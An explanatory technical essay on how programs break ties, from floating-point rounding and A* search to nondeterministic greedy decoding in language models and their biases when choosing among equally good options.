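Now suppose the planner compares two plans that collect the same three rewards. Plan A collects 0.1, then 0.2, then 0.3, and plan B collects them in the reverse order. The designer doesn't care when the rewards arrive, so the plans are tied at 0.6. But the standard format for decimal numbers on computers, called double precision, gives different totals:

| Running total | Plan A | Plan B |
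|---|---|---|
| After one reward | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| After two | 0.30000000000000004 | 0.5 |
| After three | 0.6000000000000001 | 0.6 |

Argmax returns plan A, even if plan B comes first in the list, because plan A's score is higher by about one part in five quadrillion.

Double precision keeps 53 significant binary digits. In binary, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 go on forever, as one third does in decimal, so the computer stores the nearest numbers it can. It rounds again after each addition. In plan A, both additions give a result exactly halfway between two numbers that the computer can store. The standard rule is to take the one whose last binary digit is 0, which here is the larger one both times, and this rounding breaks the tie between the plans.

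The plans are tied by the designer's standard, but the program compares only the stored totals, which differ. An observer who added up the rewards by hand would expect the program to apply its tie rule, but it never reaches that rule. To predict the result, the observer would have to repeat the program's additions in the same order. Of the six possible orders, the two that add 0.1 last give 0.6, and the other four give 0.6000000000000001.

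The designer could count the rewards in tenths, so that both plans score exactly 6. If the rewards can't be converted to whole numbers like this, the program can treat scores as tied when they differ by less than a small tolerance, say a billionth. Comparing options in pairs this way has the same problem as Luce's coffee drinker, because A can tie with B and B with C while A beats C. It is better to find the top score first and treat every option within the tolerance of it as tied, which gives the same set of options whatever order they are listed in.

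Rounding the scores to fewer digits works less well because it can separate scores that are almost equal. For example, when rounded to one decimal place, 0.6499 becomes 0.6 and 0.6501 becomes 0.7.

### Exact numbers and comparisons that never end

Exact arithmetic can replace a tolerance when the scores are fractions, since a program can add 1/10, 2/10 and 3/10 in any order and always get 6/10. But a score may also involve π, or a square root or logarithm that no fraction equals exactly.

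A program can still specify such a number exactly by giving a way to approximate it as closely as anyone likes. The French mathematician Émile Borel proposed this definition in about 1912, according to *Computability and analysis* (Avigad and Brattka, 2012). The blog post *Toward an API for the real numbers* (2020) describes a modern version in which each number is a small program that takes an error tolerance and returns a fraction within that tolerance of the number.

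To compare two such numbers, we can ask for closer and closer fractions. If the numbers differ by 10⁻³⁰, fractions accurate to 10⁻³¹ will show which is larger. But if they are equal, the comparison never ends, because at every stage they might still differ further along. Borel had noticed this, and the logician Gordon Rice later proved that no other method can always tell whether two such numbers are equal. One way to prove it uses Alan Turing's result that no program can always tell whether another program will ever stop:

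1. Take any program P. Let x be 2⁻ⁿ if P stops after n steps, and 0 if P never stops.
2. We can approximate x as closely as we like. To find it to within 2⁻ᵏ, run P for k steps. If P has stopped, we know x exactly. If it hasn't, x is smaller than 2⁻ᵏ, so 0 is close enough.
3. Let one plan be worth 0.6 and another 0.6 + x. The plans are tied exactly when P never stops.
4. A program that could recognise every tie could therefore tell whether any given program ever stops, which Turing showed is impossible.

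This rules out a method that works for all such numbers, but many cases are easy. *Towards an API for the Real Numbers* describes exact arithmetic for a calculator, whose users expect it to recognise equal results. The design uses number theory to decide whether two results are equal in many of the cases that come up.

Dowek (2023), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and non deterministic computation over the real numbers*, explains the difficulty in terms of continuity. Under the definition used there, every computable function of real numbers is continuous. A test for equality jumps from "no" to "yes" at a single point, so it is not computable, and Lamport's ass faces a similar obstacle.

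A planner usually needs only to find a plan that is good enough, not to determine whether two plans are exactly tied. If it can accept a loss of 0.001, it can compute each plan's value to within 0.0005 and take the plan with the larger approximation. This always finishes, and the chosen plan is at most 0.001 worse than the other. *Extracting efficient exact real number computation from proofs in constructive type theory* (2022) calls this kind of comparison "soft", and *Admissibly Represented Spaces and Qcb-Spaces* (2020) describes similar tests as a computable substitute for exact ones.

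Near a tie, a soft comparison can go either way, depending on which approximations the program computes. So two programs that approximate the same exact values by different methods may choose different plans. Ordinary rounding has a similar effect. The program stores each value in a fixed number of bits, so it can always finish the comparison, but it is comparing the rounded values rather than the original ones.

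A robot that can turn its wheels to any angle within a range may also be unable to find the best angle exactly. Ernst Specker, a Swiss mathematician, constructed a function that a program can compute everywhere between 0 and 1 but that reaches its maximum only at points no program can compute. If that function gave the score for each angle, a program could still find an angle whose score was as close to the best as anyone wanted.

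### Ties that affect how long a search takes

It doesn't matter which tie rule the robot uses if left and right are equally good in every way. But two options can have the same score and still differ in something else the designer cares about, such as how long the program takes.

A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard method for finding the shortest route from a start to a goal. For each place it has discovered but not yet explored, it adds the distance travelled to get there to an estimate of the distance left, which must never be too high. It then explores the place with the lowest total. Ties are very common. *Tie-Breaking Strategies for Cost-Optimal Best First Search* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017) quotes the original 1968 paper, which told programmers to resolve ties "arbitrarily", but always in favor of a goal. Any tie-breaking rule leads to a shortest route, but some rules take far longer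 to find one.

*Expansion Counts under Standard A\* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau* (Fukunaga, 2026) gives an example on a small grid. The starting square has one exit into a corridor that leads to the goal and another into a dead end. The first squares beyond the two exits have the same total and the same estimated distance to the goal. If the program breaks such ties by exploring the square it discovered first, it goes down the corridor and explores 10 squares. If it chooses the most recently discovered square instead, it enters the dead end, has to search all of it, and explores 27 squares.

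Swapping the grid's rows and columns reverses the result, because the program still lists neighbouring squares in the order up, right, down, left. The gap between the two rules also grows with the size of the grid. When both legs of the corridor are 102 steps long, one rule explores 204 squares and the other 10,406. Fukunaga compares nine standard rules and proves that, for any two of them, each can beat the other by any margin, given a suitable problem.

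No rule is always best, but some do better on typical problems. Asai and Fukunaga tested three simple rules on 1,104 planning problems from past competitions, allowing five minutes for each problem. They also tested the rules on a planner that first narrows the choice to the tied states with the lowest estimated remaining cost.

| Rule for remaining ties | Problems solved | Problems solved with the extra step |
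|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | 443 | 558 |
| Newest first | 558 | 565 |
| Random (average of 10 runs) | About 449 | About 559 |

Newest-first does well because it keeps following the path it is on, and along a path of tied states the estimated remaining cost never rises. Oldest-first goes back to earlier states. The extra step, which also steers the search towards the goal, removes most of oldest-first's disadvantage.

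The routes through the tied states therefore had equal costs, but some of the states led to a finished plan sooner than others. The designer has a good reason to choose newest-first as a general rule, even though it may settle a particular tie badly.

Fukunaga also shows that, under fairly mild conditions, multiplying the estimate by any number below 1 makes the program explore the same places whichever tie rule it uses. But the program then has to explore every place that it would have explored under at least one of the tie rules.

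### Ties that affect another player

A tie rule can also affect other people. *Tie-breaking in self interest cumulative subtraction games* (Bhagat, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two players, Alice and Bob, take turns removing pebbles from a heap and keep what they take. Each wants as many pebbles as possible and doesn't care how many the other gets.

Suppose they may take only 3 or 5 pebbles at a time, and the heap has 14. If both play perfectly, Alice can start in two ways:

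- She takes 3, Bob takes 3, she takes 5 and Bob takes 3. Alice has 8 pebbles and Bob has 6.
- She takes 5, Bob takes 5 and she takes 3. Alice has 8, Bob has 5, and nobody can take the last pebble.

The two moves are truly tied for Alice, but not for Bob. Under a "friendly" tie rule, which favours the other player, she takes 3 and Bob gets an extra pebble. Under an "antagonistic" rule, she takes 5.

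Bhagat and colleagues prove that in games with two permitted moves, neither player does worse when both are friendly than when both are antagonistic. A player who switches from friendly to antagonistic never gains, and may leave the other player with fewer pebbles. If the larger move is at least twice the smaller, the tie rules make no difference. They conjecture that mutual friendliness is also never worse in games with more moves, and they found no exception in tests on 1,600 randomly generated sets of moves, with heaps of up to 300.

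With more moves, however, a player can sometimes gain by being the only one to become antagonistic, as with moves of 4, 5 and 9 and a heap of 61. The rule applies only when the player has nothing to gain, but it can still help because the other player knows the rule and takes it into account earlier in the game.

In a simpler game, Bob can stop at once, which gives him 3 and Alice 2, or he can let Alice press one of two buttons. Both buttons give her 10, but one gives Bob 5 and the other gives him nothing. If Bob knows that Alice is friendly and will press the button that gives him 5, he lets her choose and she gets 10. If he knows that she is antagonistic and will press the other one, he stops and she gets 2. So although Alice is indifferent between the buttons, she has a strong reason to want Bob to expect her to be friendly.

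Schools face a similar question when two applicants for the last place have equal scores. Even if the school has no preference between them, the choice matters to the students. Bhagat and colleagues point out that a fixed priority list favours the same students every time, while a lottery treats them equally.

### Two identical programs in a doorway

A rule that settles every tie for one program can fail when two copies of the program meet. Suppose two robots running the same program arrive at opposite sides of a doorway at the same moment. Only one can go through at a time, and it makes no difference which goes first. Because both follow the same rule, they either both go and block each other or both wait.

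More complicated rules don't help. In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin proved that identical deterministic processes in a symmetric network can't be guaranteed to elect a leader, meaning to end up with exactly one of them in a special role. For the two robots, the argument is short:

1. The robots start in the same state and have the same view of each other.
2. A deterministic program in the same state always does the same thing, so they make the same move and send the same message.
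3. Each therefore receives the same message as the other, and they are in the same state again.
4. The same applies to every later step, so neither can ever be the only one to go.

The robots could back away, exchange messages or count to a thousand, but they would all do it at the same time. In practice one robot may happen to run slightly faster, which would break the symmetry, but the program can't rely on that. A rule that the first to arrive goes first doesn't always help either, because when the robots arrive at almost the same time, deciding which was first is the arbiter's problem again.

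If the robots have different serial numbers, the one with the lower number can go first. Otherwise, each robot can toss a coin, going on heads and waiting on tails. If both go, they stop before they collide, back up and try again.

| First robot | Second robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Both go, and they try again |
| Heads | Tails | The first goes through |
| Tails | Heads | The second goes through |
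| Tails | Tails | Both wait, and they try again |

The four results are equally likely, so each round succeeds with a probability of one half. Let E be the average number of rounds they need. They always use one round, and half the time they are then back where they started, so

E = 1 + E/2

which gives E = 2. The probability that they are still stuck after n rounds is (1/2)ⁿ, or about one in a thousand after ten rounds. It never reaches zero, so tossing coins doesn't guarantee success by any fixed round.

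The coins also have to be independent. If both robots use the same pseudorandom generator with the same seed, they get the same result in every round and stay at the doorway forever. With the small generator described earlier, seeds of 7 and 8 give first numbers of 6 and 11, respectively. If numbers below 8 mean "go", the robot with seed 7 goes through in the first round.

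## A language model at temperature zero

A language model writes text by selecting options much as the delivery robot's planner does, but it has tens of thousands to select from each time. The options are *tokens* (words or parts of words), and the model's vocabulary is a numbered list of them.

### From scores to a token

The program that runs the model repeats three steps:

1. It takes the text so far and uses the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training, to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is called a *logit*.
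2. It converts the logits into probabilities. If a token has logit z and the temperature is T, its probability is proportional to e^(z/T).
3. It draws a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

Suppose the text so far is "She took the cup on the", and the logits are 12.40 for "left", 12.38 for "right" and 9.00 for "table".

| Temperature | "left" | "right" | "table" |
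|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.7% | 48.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.0% |

Lowering the temperature makes the token with the highest logit more likely to be chosen. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the program just takes the token with the highest logit, a method engineers call *greedy decoding*.

Two tokens with exactly equal logits have equal probabilities at every temperature above zero, but at zero the program needs a rule for breaking the tie. SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, takes the first of the tied tokens, according to *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026). Every token has a permanent number, so this order is fixed, like the one that made the robot go left.

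At temperature zero, a language model often gives different text for the same prompt. We would expect the same logits, and therefore the same tokens, every time, because greedy decoding uses no random numbers and the weights don't change between requests.

### How rounding creates a tie

Most models run in 16-bit formats, which save memory and time. A common one, *bfloat16*, keeps only 8 significant binary digits. A number between 8 and 16 uses four of them before the binary point, which leaves four after it, so bfloat16 can store only multiples of 1/16, or 0.0625, in this range.

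The numbers the format can store nearest to our logits are 12.375 and 12.4375. Both 12.38 and 12.40 are closer to 12.375, so the computer stores them both as that number. The near tie between "left" and "right" is now exact, and if "right" comes earlier in the vocabulary, the program selects it despite its lower original score. Another 16-bit format, FP16, keeps 11 significant binary digits, so it would store the logits as about 12.383 and 12.398, and the program would select "left".

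Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that such ties matter in practice. They gave 100 maths problems to TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion weights, once in bfloat16 and once in FP16. The two texts differed for 59 problems. In 30 of these, the top two logits in bfloat16 were exactly equal where the texts first differed.

Rounding can also reverse a near tie, because errors build up throughout the calculation. The second token overtakes the first when its error exceeds the first's by more than the gap between their logits. If "left" leads "right" by 0.02, errors of −0.010 for "left" and +0.015 for "right" put "right" ahead. In TinyLlama, switching number formats typically changed a logit by about 0.026.

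Du and colleagues tried adding a tolerance by grouping logits into bins 0.001 wide and taking the lowest-numbered token in the top bin, but the share of identical texts stayed at 41%. This isn't surprising, because neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 8 and 16 are more than 0.06 apart, so the bins could merge few logits that weren't already equal. They raised the share to 63% by recalculating the top logits more precisely whenever they were within 0.001 of each other.

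### How other users' requests can settle a near tie

Rounding alone doesn't explain why the same model, on the same machine and in the same format, gives different answers to the same prompt. A common explanation is that a graphics chip (GPU) divides each sum among many cores, and the order of the additions depends on which core finishes first.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), written by Horace He, rejects this explanation. Multiplying the same two grids of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time. The calculations that produce a model's logits generally avoid operations in which the order depends on which core finishes first. He traces the variation to the way servers group requests:

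1. A server processes many users' requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
2. With a large batch, there is enough work for each core to do whole sums by itself.
3. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the program may split each sum among several cores and combine their partial totals.
4. Splitting a sum changes the order of the additions, and with it the rounding.
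5. If two tokens are nearly tied, the change in rounding can reverse them.

Suppose a program adds 8, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.03, rounding to bfloat16 after each addition. A single core that adds them in order gets 8, because 8.03 rounds back to 8 every time. If two cores take two numbers each, the first gets 8 and the second gets 0.06, and their total rounds to 8.0625. GPUs usually keep more digits while adding, so the differences are smaller but arise in the same way.

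Other users' requests affect only how the server divides up the work, and nothing they write enters the sum. An operator who sent the server exactly the same set of requests again would get the same answers, so the server is deterministic from the operator's side. A user who controls only one of those requests can't repeat the others, so the user sees answers vary for no visible reason.

To measure the variation, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens and first differed over Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Most of the 80 versions must have split later, at other near ties.

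The 992 and the 8 show how often the server's batching happened to produce each continuation, not the probabilities the model gave them. Those probabilities may have been almost equal, with only a few unusual batch sizes making "New York City" the more probable. With the same model weights, the split could have been quite different on a busier day.

### How much the answers vary

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on test scores. They ran four models at temperature zero under 12 conditions, made up of two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. They also compared bfloat16 and FP16 with FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps 24 significant digits. On the AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, these were the standard deviations of the models' accuracy across the 12 conditions, in percentage points:

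| Model | bfloat16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

Each problem on this test counts for 3.3 points, so the largest figure amounts to almost three problems. That is enough to make one model look better than another when only the hardware differed. On a larger set of 500 problems, the first model's texts diverged on more than 90% of problems in bfloat16 and on 2.2% in FP32.

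The two DeepSeek models vary the most. They are reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, so near ties have many more chances to occur. If a change of conditions reverses one token in 10,000, an answer of 100 tokens has about a 1% chance of diverging, while a chain of thought of 30,000 tokens has about a 95% chance. Yuan and colleagues also found that the top two tokens in reasoning models often have very similar probabilities.

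In one reported example of such a split, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first run. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. These probabilities imply that the two logits differed by ln(49.75/43.91), or 0.125, in the first run and by almost nothing in the second. Bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step may account for the difference between a clear lead for "know" and a tie.

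Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation to the order in which parallel threads run, an explanation that Thinking Machines Lab rejects. Yuan's team compared different batch sizes and hardware rather than repeating a single setting, so their measurements don't show which of the two explanations is right. In both explanations the order of the additions changes, and calculating with more digits reduces the effect.

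### How one token changes the rest

The model computes the next logits from all the text so far, including the tokens it has already selected. Once two runs have selected different tokens, they therefore differ in their text as well as in rounding, as when one has written "New York City" and the other "Queens, New York".

Gond and colleagues processed 350 requests with Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then on a busy server. The two versions of an answer commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

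The later differences can matter much more than the token that started them. When Du and colleagues gave 100 maths problems to another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, 9 of its answers were correct only in bfloat16 and 10 only in FP16, although the total scores, 27 and 28, differed by just one. The differences mattered less on a set of programming problems, where the same model wrote identical text for only 26.2% of the problems, but its two programs both passed the tests or both failed for 97.6%.

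A tie between two logits therefore applies only to the next token. The tied tokens can still lead to very different results, as tied states in a planner's search can. A user who wants the right answer would care whether the model picked "know" or "have" if one of them led to a mistake 2,000 tokens later, but nobody can tell from the two logits whether one will.

### Repeatable answers and their cost

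Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the GPU programs to add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, a program that has to split a sum of 1,000 terms always cuts it into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, instead of adjusting the size of the pieces to the number of idle cores. With these *batch-invariant* programs, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

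Batch-invariant processing was slower. A server running a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers in the usual way and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved version took 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than usual.

SGLang and vLLM, another popular program for running models, now offer deterministic modes. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second in their main tests. The mode also slows down requests that don't need it. When one request out of 11 required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the mode's slower programs, and output fell from 931 tokens per second to about 415.

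Their alternative, LLM-42, first generates tokens at full speed. It then recalculates the recent ones in a group of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order. If a token comes out differently, it goes back to that token and continues from there. Only requests that need repeatable answers go through this check. In the same test, the server produced 911 tokens a second. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a repeatable size. Most GPU programs give a request the same result anywhere in a batch of fixed size, so they can keep their faster methods.

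More precise arithmetic also helps, but FP32 takes roughly twice the memory and time of bfloat16. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the texts diverged. Harmful rounding becomes rarer, but the order of the additions can still vary, so the method can't guarantee identical answers.

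Besides varying the batch size, a server may process a long prompt in pieces, or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began the same way. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang kept every logit identical through such changes. With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every test. With Gemma3-4B, both programs failed some tests of every kind, and when the server split prompts into pieces of different sizes, vLLM's logits matched in none of the 90 comparisons. Most changes in a logit are too small to change the token, so the text would not necessarily have differed each time.

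Qin and colleagues then built their own program, Vosti, and used automated proof checkers to show that batching, splitting and reuse cannot change its logits, assuming among other things that the compiler works correctly. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It was faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but slower than the ordinary modes of both programs.

### What a designer must record

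To reproduce a selection exactly, a designer needs everything that can affect the logits or the final step from logits to token:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The weights and the full prompt, including any hidden instructions | They determine what the logits would be without rounding |
| The number format | It determines how the computer rounds |
| The software version and settings | They determine the order of additions and the tie rule |
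| The type and number of GPUs | They can also change the order of additions |
| The batch sizes, the splitting of the prompt and any reuse of stored results | They can change the order of additions from one request to the next |
| The temperature and, above zero, the seed and the generator's state | They determine how the program goes from logits to a token |

The batch is the hardest of these to record, because it can change with every token as other requests arrive and finish. The designer of a system like Vosti can leave it out of the record, because Qin and colleagues' definition of determinism requires the same configuration, prompt and starting sampler state to produce identical logits and tokens, however the server schedules the work.

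The record of a run needs to include more than the seed. Gond and colleagues describe how SGLang, above temperature zero, can use a seed to compute a random-looking amount for each token, add it to the token's logit, and choose the token with the highest total. The same seed gives the same amounts, but two totals can be nearly tied, just as two logits can, and rounding can then determine which is higher. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also notes that small changes in the probabilities can change which tokens a program samples.

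Someone who uses a model over the internet has much less information to work with. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide tells users who want repeatable answers to fix the seed and all other settings, and to check a "system fingerprint" that changes when the company changes its configuration. OpenAI warns of a small chance that answers will differ even when all of these match. Microsoft, which also offers a seed setting, calls some variation in such cases "not uncommon". The fingerprint can't rule out this variation, since OpenAI may change it only a few times a year, while a server's batches change from moment to moment.

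Some users can't set the temperature to zero. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request to the model Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error if it sets the temperature.

A company may also settle close choices between words on purpose. Anthropic marks text from many of its Claude models with an invisible watermark. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) describes the watermark as a subtle influence on which words the model selects, and Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026) describes it as working through "low-stakes" selections between words. A reader can't tell whether the watermark, a random draw or rounding settled the choice between two words that would have done equally well.

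### Reproducing a selection and explaining it

A designer with a complete record can rerun the model and get "right" instead of "left" every time. This proves that the record was complete, but it doesn't show which item made the difference. To find out, the designer has to look at the logits and change one thing at a time. If the two logits were both 12.375, and the program selects "left" when it uses FP32, then rounding created the tie and the program used vocabulary order to break it.

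That explains what broke the tie, but not why the model gave "left" and "right" such similar scores. The explanation for the scores is in the weights and the training that produced them, and a perfect replay would only compute the same scores again. The lower vocabulary number of "right" caused the model to choose it but, like the glint on the cup, was not a reason to prefer it.

Batch-invariant programs add numbers in the same order whatever the traffic, but another fixed order might have favoured the other token every time. A repeatable answer can also be wrong, as Du and colleagues point out about their own method. Under Qin and colleagues' definition, a program would be deterministic even if it always computed the same wrong logits.

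People can also explain a selection that they can't reproduce. Thinking Machines Lab could explain why 8 of the 1,000 texts had "New York City" where the others had "Queens, New York". The server's load had changed the batch size, which had changed the rounding. But without a record of the batches, nobody could recreate the conditions that produced any one of those eight texts.

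## A language model asked to pick among equal options

A user who asks a language model for a number from 1 to 100 usually has no reason to prefer one number to another, so all hundred options are equally good for the user. The model's logits for those numbers are rarely equal, though, and the logits largely determine which number it outputs.

### Numbers, coins and words

In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) studied 18 lines of open models, none with more than 8 billion weights. Ansari prompted each model for a random integer between 1 and an upper limit, and computed the probability of each answer from the logits instead of collecting answers. With a limit of 30, equal probabilities would be 3.3% each, but one version of Google's Gemma 3 gave 17 a probability of 99.96%.

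The study covered 33 combinations of a chat model and a prompt format. These were the most common favourites:

| Range | Most common favourite | Combinations with that favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 30 of 33 |
| 1 to 10 | 7 | 28 of 33 |
| 1 to 20 | 14 | 12 of 33 |
| 1 to 30 | 17 | 14 of 33 |
| 1 to 100 | 42 | 13 of 33 |

The models mostly agree on short ranges and often disagree on long ones. They almost never give the first or last number in the range, and between 1 and 100 they hardly ever give a multiple of 10. People also have favourites, but weaker ones. In surveys that Ansari cites, 28% of 1,770 people asked to name a digit from 0 to 9 said 7.

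Larger models behave similarly. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) gave 165 models ten simple requests in four languages, usually 30 times each. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max gave 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 most often gave 47 and Llama 3.3 most often gave 53. For a typical model and request, the most common answer made up 71% of answers. The answers differed so much between models that Bruckner could use them to check whether a company was running the model it advertised, with an error rate of about 7%.

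Models agree more about words. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers, compared with 31% of people's first answers in an older survey. When the request was just "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

Coin tosses are uneven as well. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to toss a coin in 200 separate conversations, and it gave heads 85% of the time. If the model could answer only with one of two tokens, their logits differed by ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.7. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2, the highest setting available, would halve that gap, but the model would still give heads about 70% of the time.

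Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave newer models a task close to a coin toss. The prompt offered two letters and told the model to choose one of them, say J, with a probability of one half. GPT-6 Luna chose the named letter 84% of the time, and Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it 63% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose whichever letter came second in the prompt about two times in three. Its rate for the named letter came out nearly even, at 51%, only because Foster had put that letter first in half the prompts.

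### The first option in the prompt

Foster's main experiment was a game in which two players each choose one of two letters. The *matcher* wins the larger prize if the choices correspond; otherwise the *mismatcher* does. In the simplest version, the larger prize is $200 and the smaller is $100. A matcher who has no idea what the other player will do can expect $150 from either letter, so the letters are tied.

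Six models played this version as the matcher, with prizes of three sizes, and reasoned in writing before they answered. Gemma 4 took the first letter in the prompt in all 1,440 games, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in 1,438 and Qwen3.8 in 1,432. The three commercial models, Haiku, Luna and Gemini, played 360 games each and took the first letter in 348 to 355 of them. Foster used 12 versions of the prompt with different letters and orders, so a bias toward particular letters can't explain this.

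But a matcher has a reason to take the first letter if it expects the other player to take the first option. A mismatcher with that expectation should take the second. When the models played as mismatchers for the $200 prize, Nemotron still took the first letter every time, Haiku took it about 92% of the time and Luna about 83%. Gemini's figure fell to about 58%. So Gemini may have had a reason for some of its selections as matcher, but the other three mostly seem to take the first option out of habit.

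### Whether an order effect shows indifference

A researcher who wants to know what a model prefers has to separate its preferences from this habit. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and added up the answers.

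| Behaviour | Takes x when x is A | Takes x when x is B | Pooled share for x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers x | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answers "A" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies around an average μ with a variance of σ². The probability of taking x over y is

Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

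where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. This equals 50% only if the two averages are the same. The method therefore treats a model that always answers "A" exactly as it treats an indifferent one. Mazeika and colleagues also describe models that answer more decisively across such comparisons as less indifferent.

Foster's results partly support this reading. When the models reasoned first, order mattered mainly in the tied games. It mattered much less for matchers once one letter offered a clearly better prize. But immediate answers, which Mazeika and colleagues used, can be very different. Foster also had Gemma 4 play as the matcher without reasoning, and raised the prize for matching on one option, called Top. This table shows how often Gemma 4 took Top, if we work out the average prizes by assuming that the other player is equally likely to take either option:

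| Average prize for Top and for the other option | Immediate answer, Top first | Immediate answer, Top second | After reasoning, Top first | After reasoning, Top second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 and $150 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| $250 and $150 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| $450 and $150 | 100% | 85% | 100% | 100% |

In the middle row, the model's pooled immediate answers are split exactly 50/50, but it picks Top almost every time if it can reason first. So an order effect can be a sign of a tie, but it can also hide a preference.

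For example, suppose a model's preference for x adds 1 to x's logit, and being listed first adds 5 to an option's logit. When x is first, its logit is 6 higher than the other option's, and the model picks x 99.8% of the time. When x is second, its logit is 4 lower, and the model picks it 1.8% of the time. Averaged over the two orders, the model picks x 50.8% of the time, which looks like indifference, but without the order effect it would pick x 73% of the time. Averaging the two logit differences, 6 and −4, would recover the preference of 1, but this requires access to the logits or enough answers to measure very small percentages.

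*PriceBench* (2026), a test of agents that book travel, is stricter. It requires a model to overcome its sensitivity to the order of the options before anyone can identify its preferences.

### Agents that shop

A model's tendency to pick the first option matters more when it is spending someone's money. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested shopping agents in a mock online shop and found that a product's position strongly affected whether they chose it, though the effect differed from model to model. The agents generally responded to prices, ratings and reviews in the expected directions, but by very different amounts. When two products are nearly tied, position can therefore outweigh a small difference in price or rating that the customer would care about.

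Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which agents for customers dealt with agents for businesses. To test for position effects, the researchers put three identical businesses in the search results and varied only their order. Search order had a relatively modest effect, and the order in which offers arrived mattered far more. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time. The most varied choices were GPT-4.1's in a test with building contractors, where it still took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

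An agent that accepts the first offer without waiting for others hasn't broken a tie, because it never compared the options. A person booking a hotel may reasonably do this to save time, but a program loses very little by waiting for two more offers.

If the offers are identical, the customer loses nothing whichever one the agent picks, but the businesses it passes over lose a sale. A seller who can't win on price or quality can win by replying faster or getting to the top of the list. The models in both studies are now old, and *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* warns that agents' habits can change with each upgrade, so these figures are a poor guide to what any particular agent does today.

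### Where the habits come from

In training, a language model first learns to predict a huge amount of text, which produces a *base model*. *Instruction tuning* and related methods then turn the base model into an assistant that answers requests.

There is strong evidence that tuning narrows a model's picks. Ansari compared 15 base models with their tuned versions, and every tuned version was further than its base model from giving each number an equal chance. The base model OLMo-2-7B was almost even, with a 4.5% chance for the most likely of the 30 numbers.

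Jang and colleagues tested the effect of tuning more directly. They took the difference in weights between a base model and its tuned version, and added varying amounts of it to the base model. The more they added, the worse the model became at following a requested set of probabilities. Adding 125% of the difference made it worse than the tuned version. More training on computer code, without instructions, had no such effect, so the cause seems to be instruction tuning, not extra training in general.

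It is less clear why a model settles on one number or word rather than another. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) suggests that 42 is popular because it is common in the training text. This is a conjecture, and frequency alone doesn't explain the choice of words well. Parikh found that the models' favourite answer was the one most common in ordinary text in only 14 of 96 categories. Of the 122 different words models gave for "Pick a word", "serendipity" ranked 113th by frequency in ordinary text.

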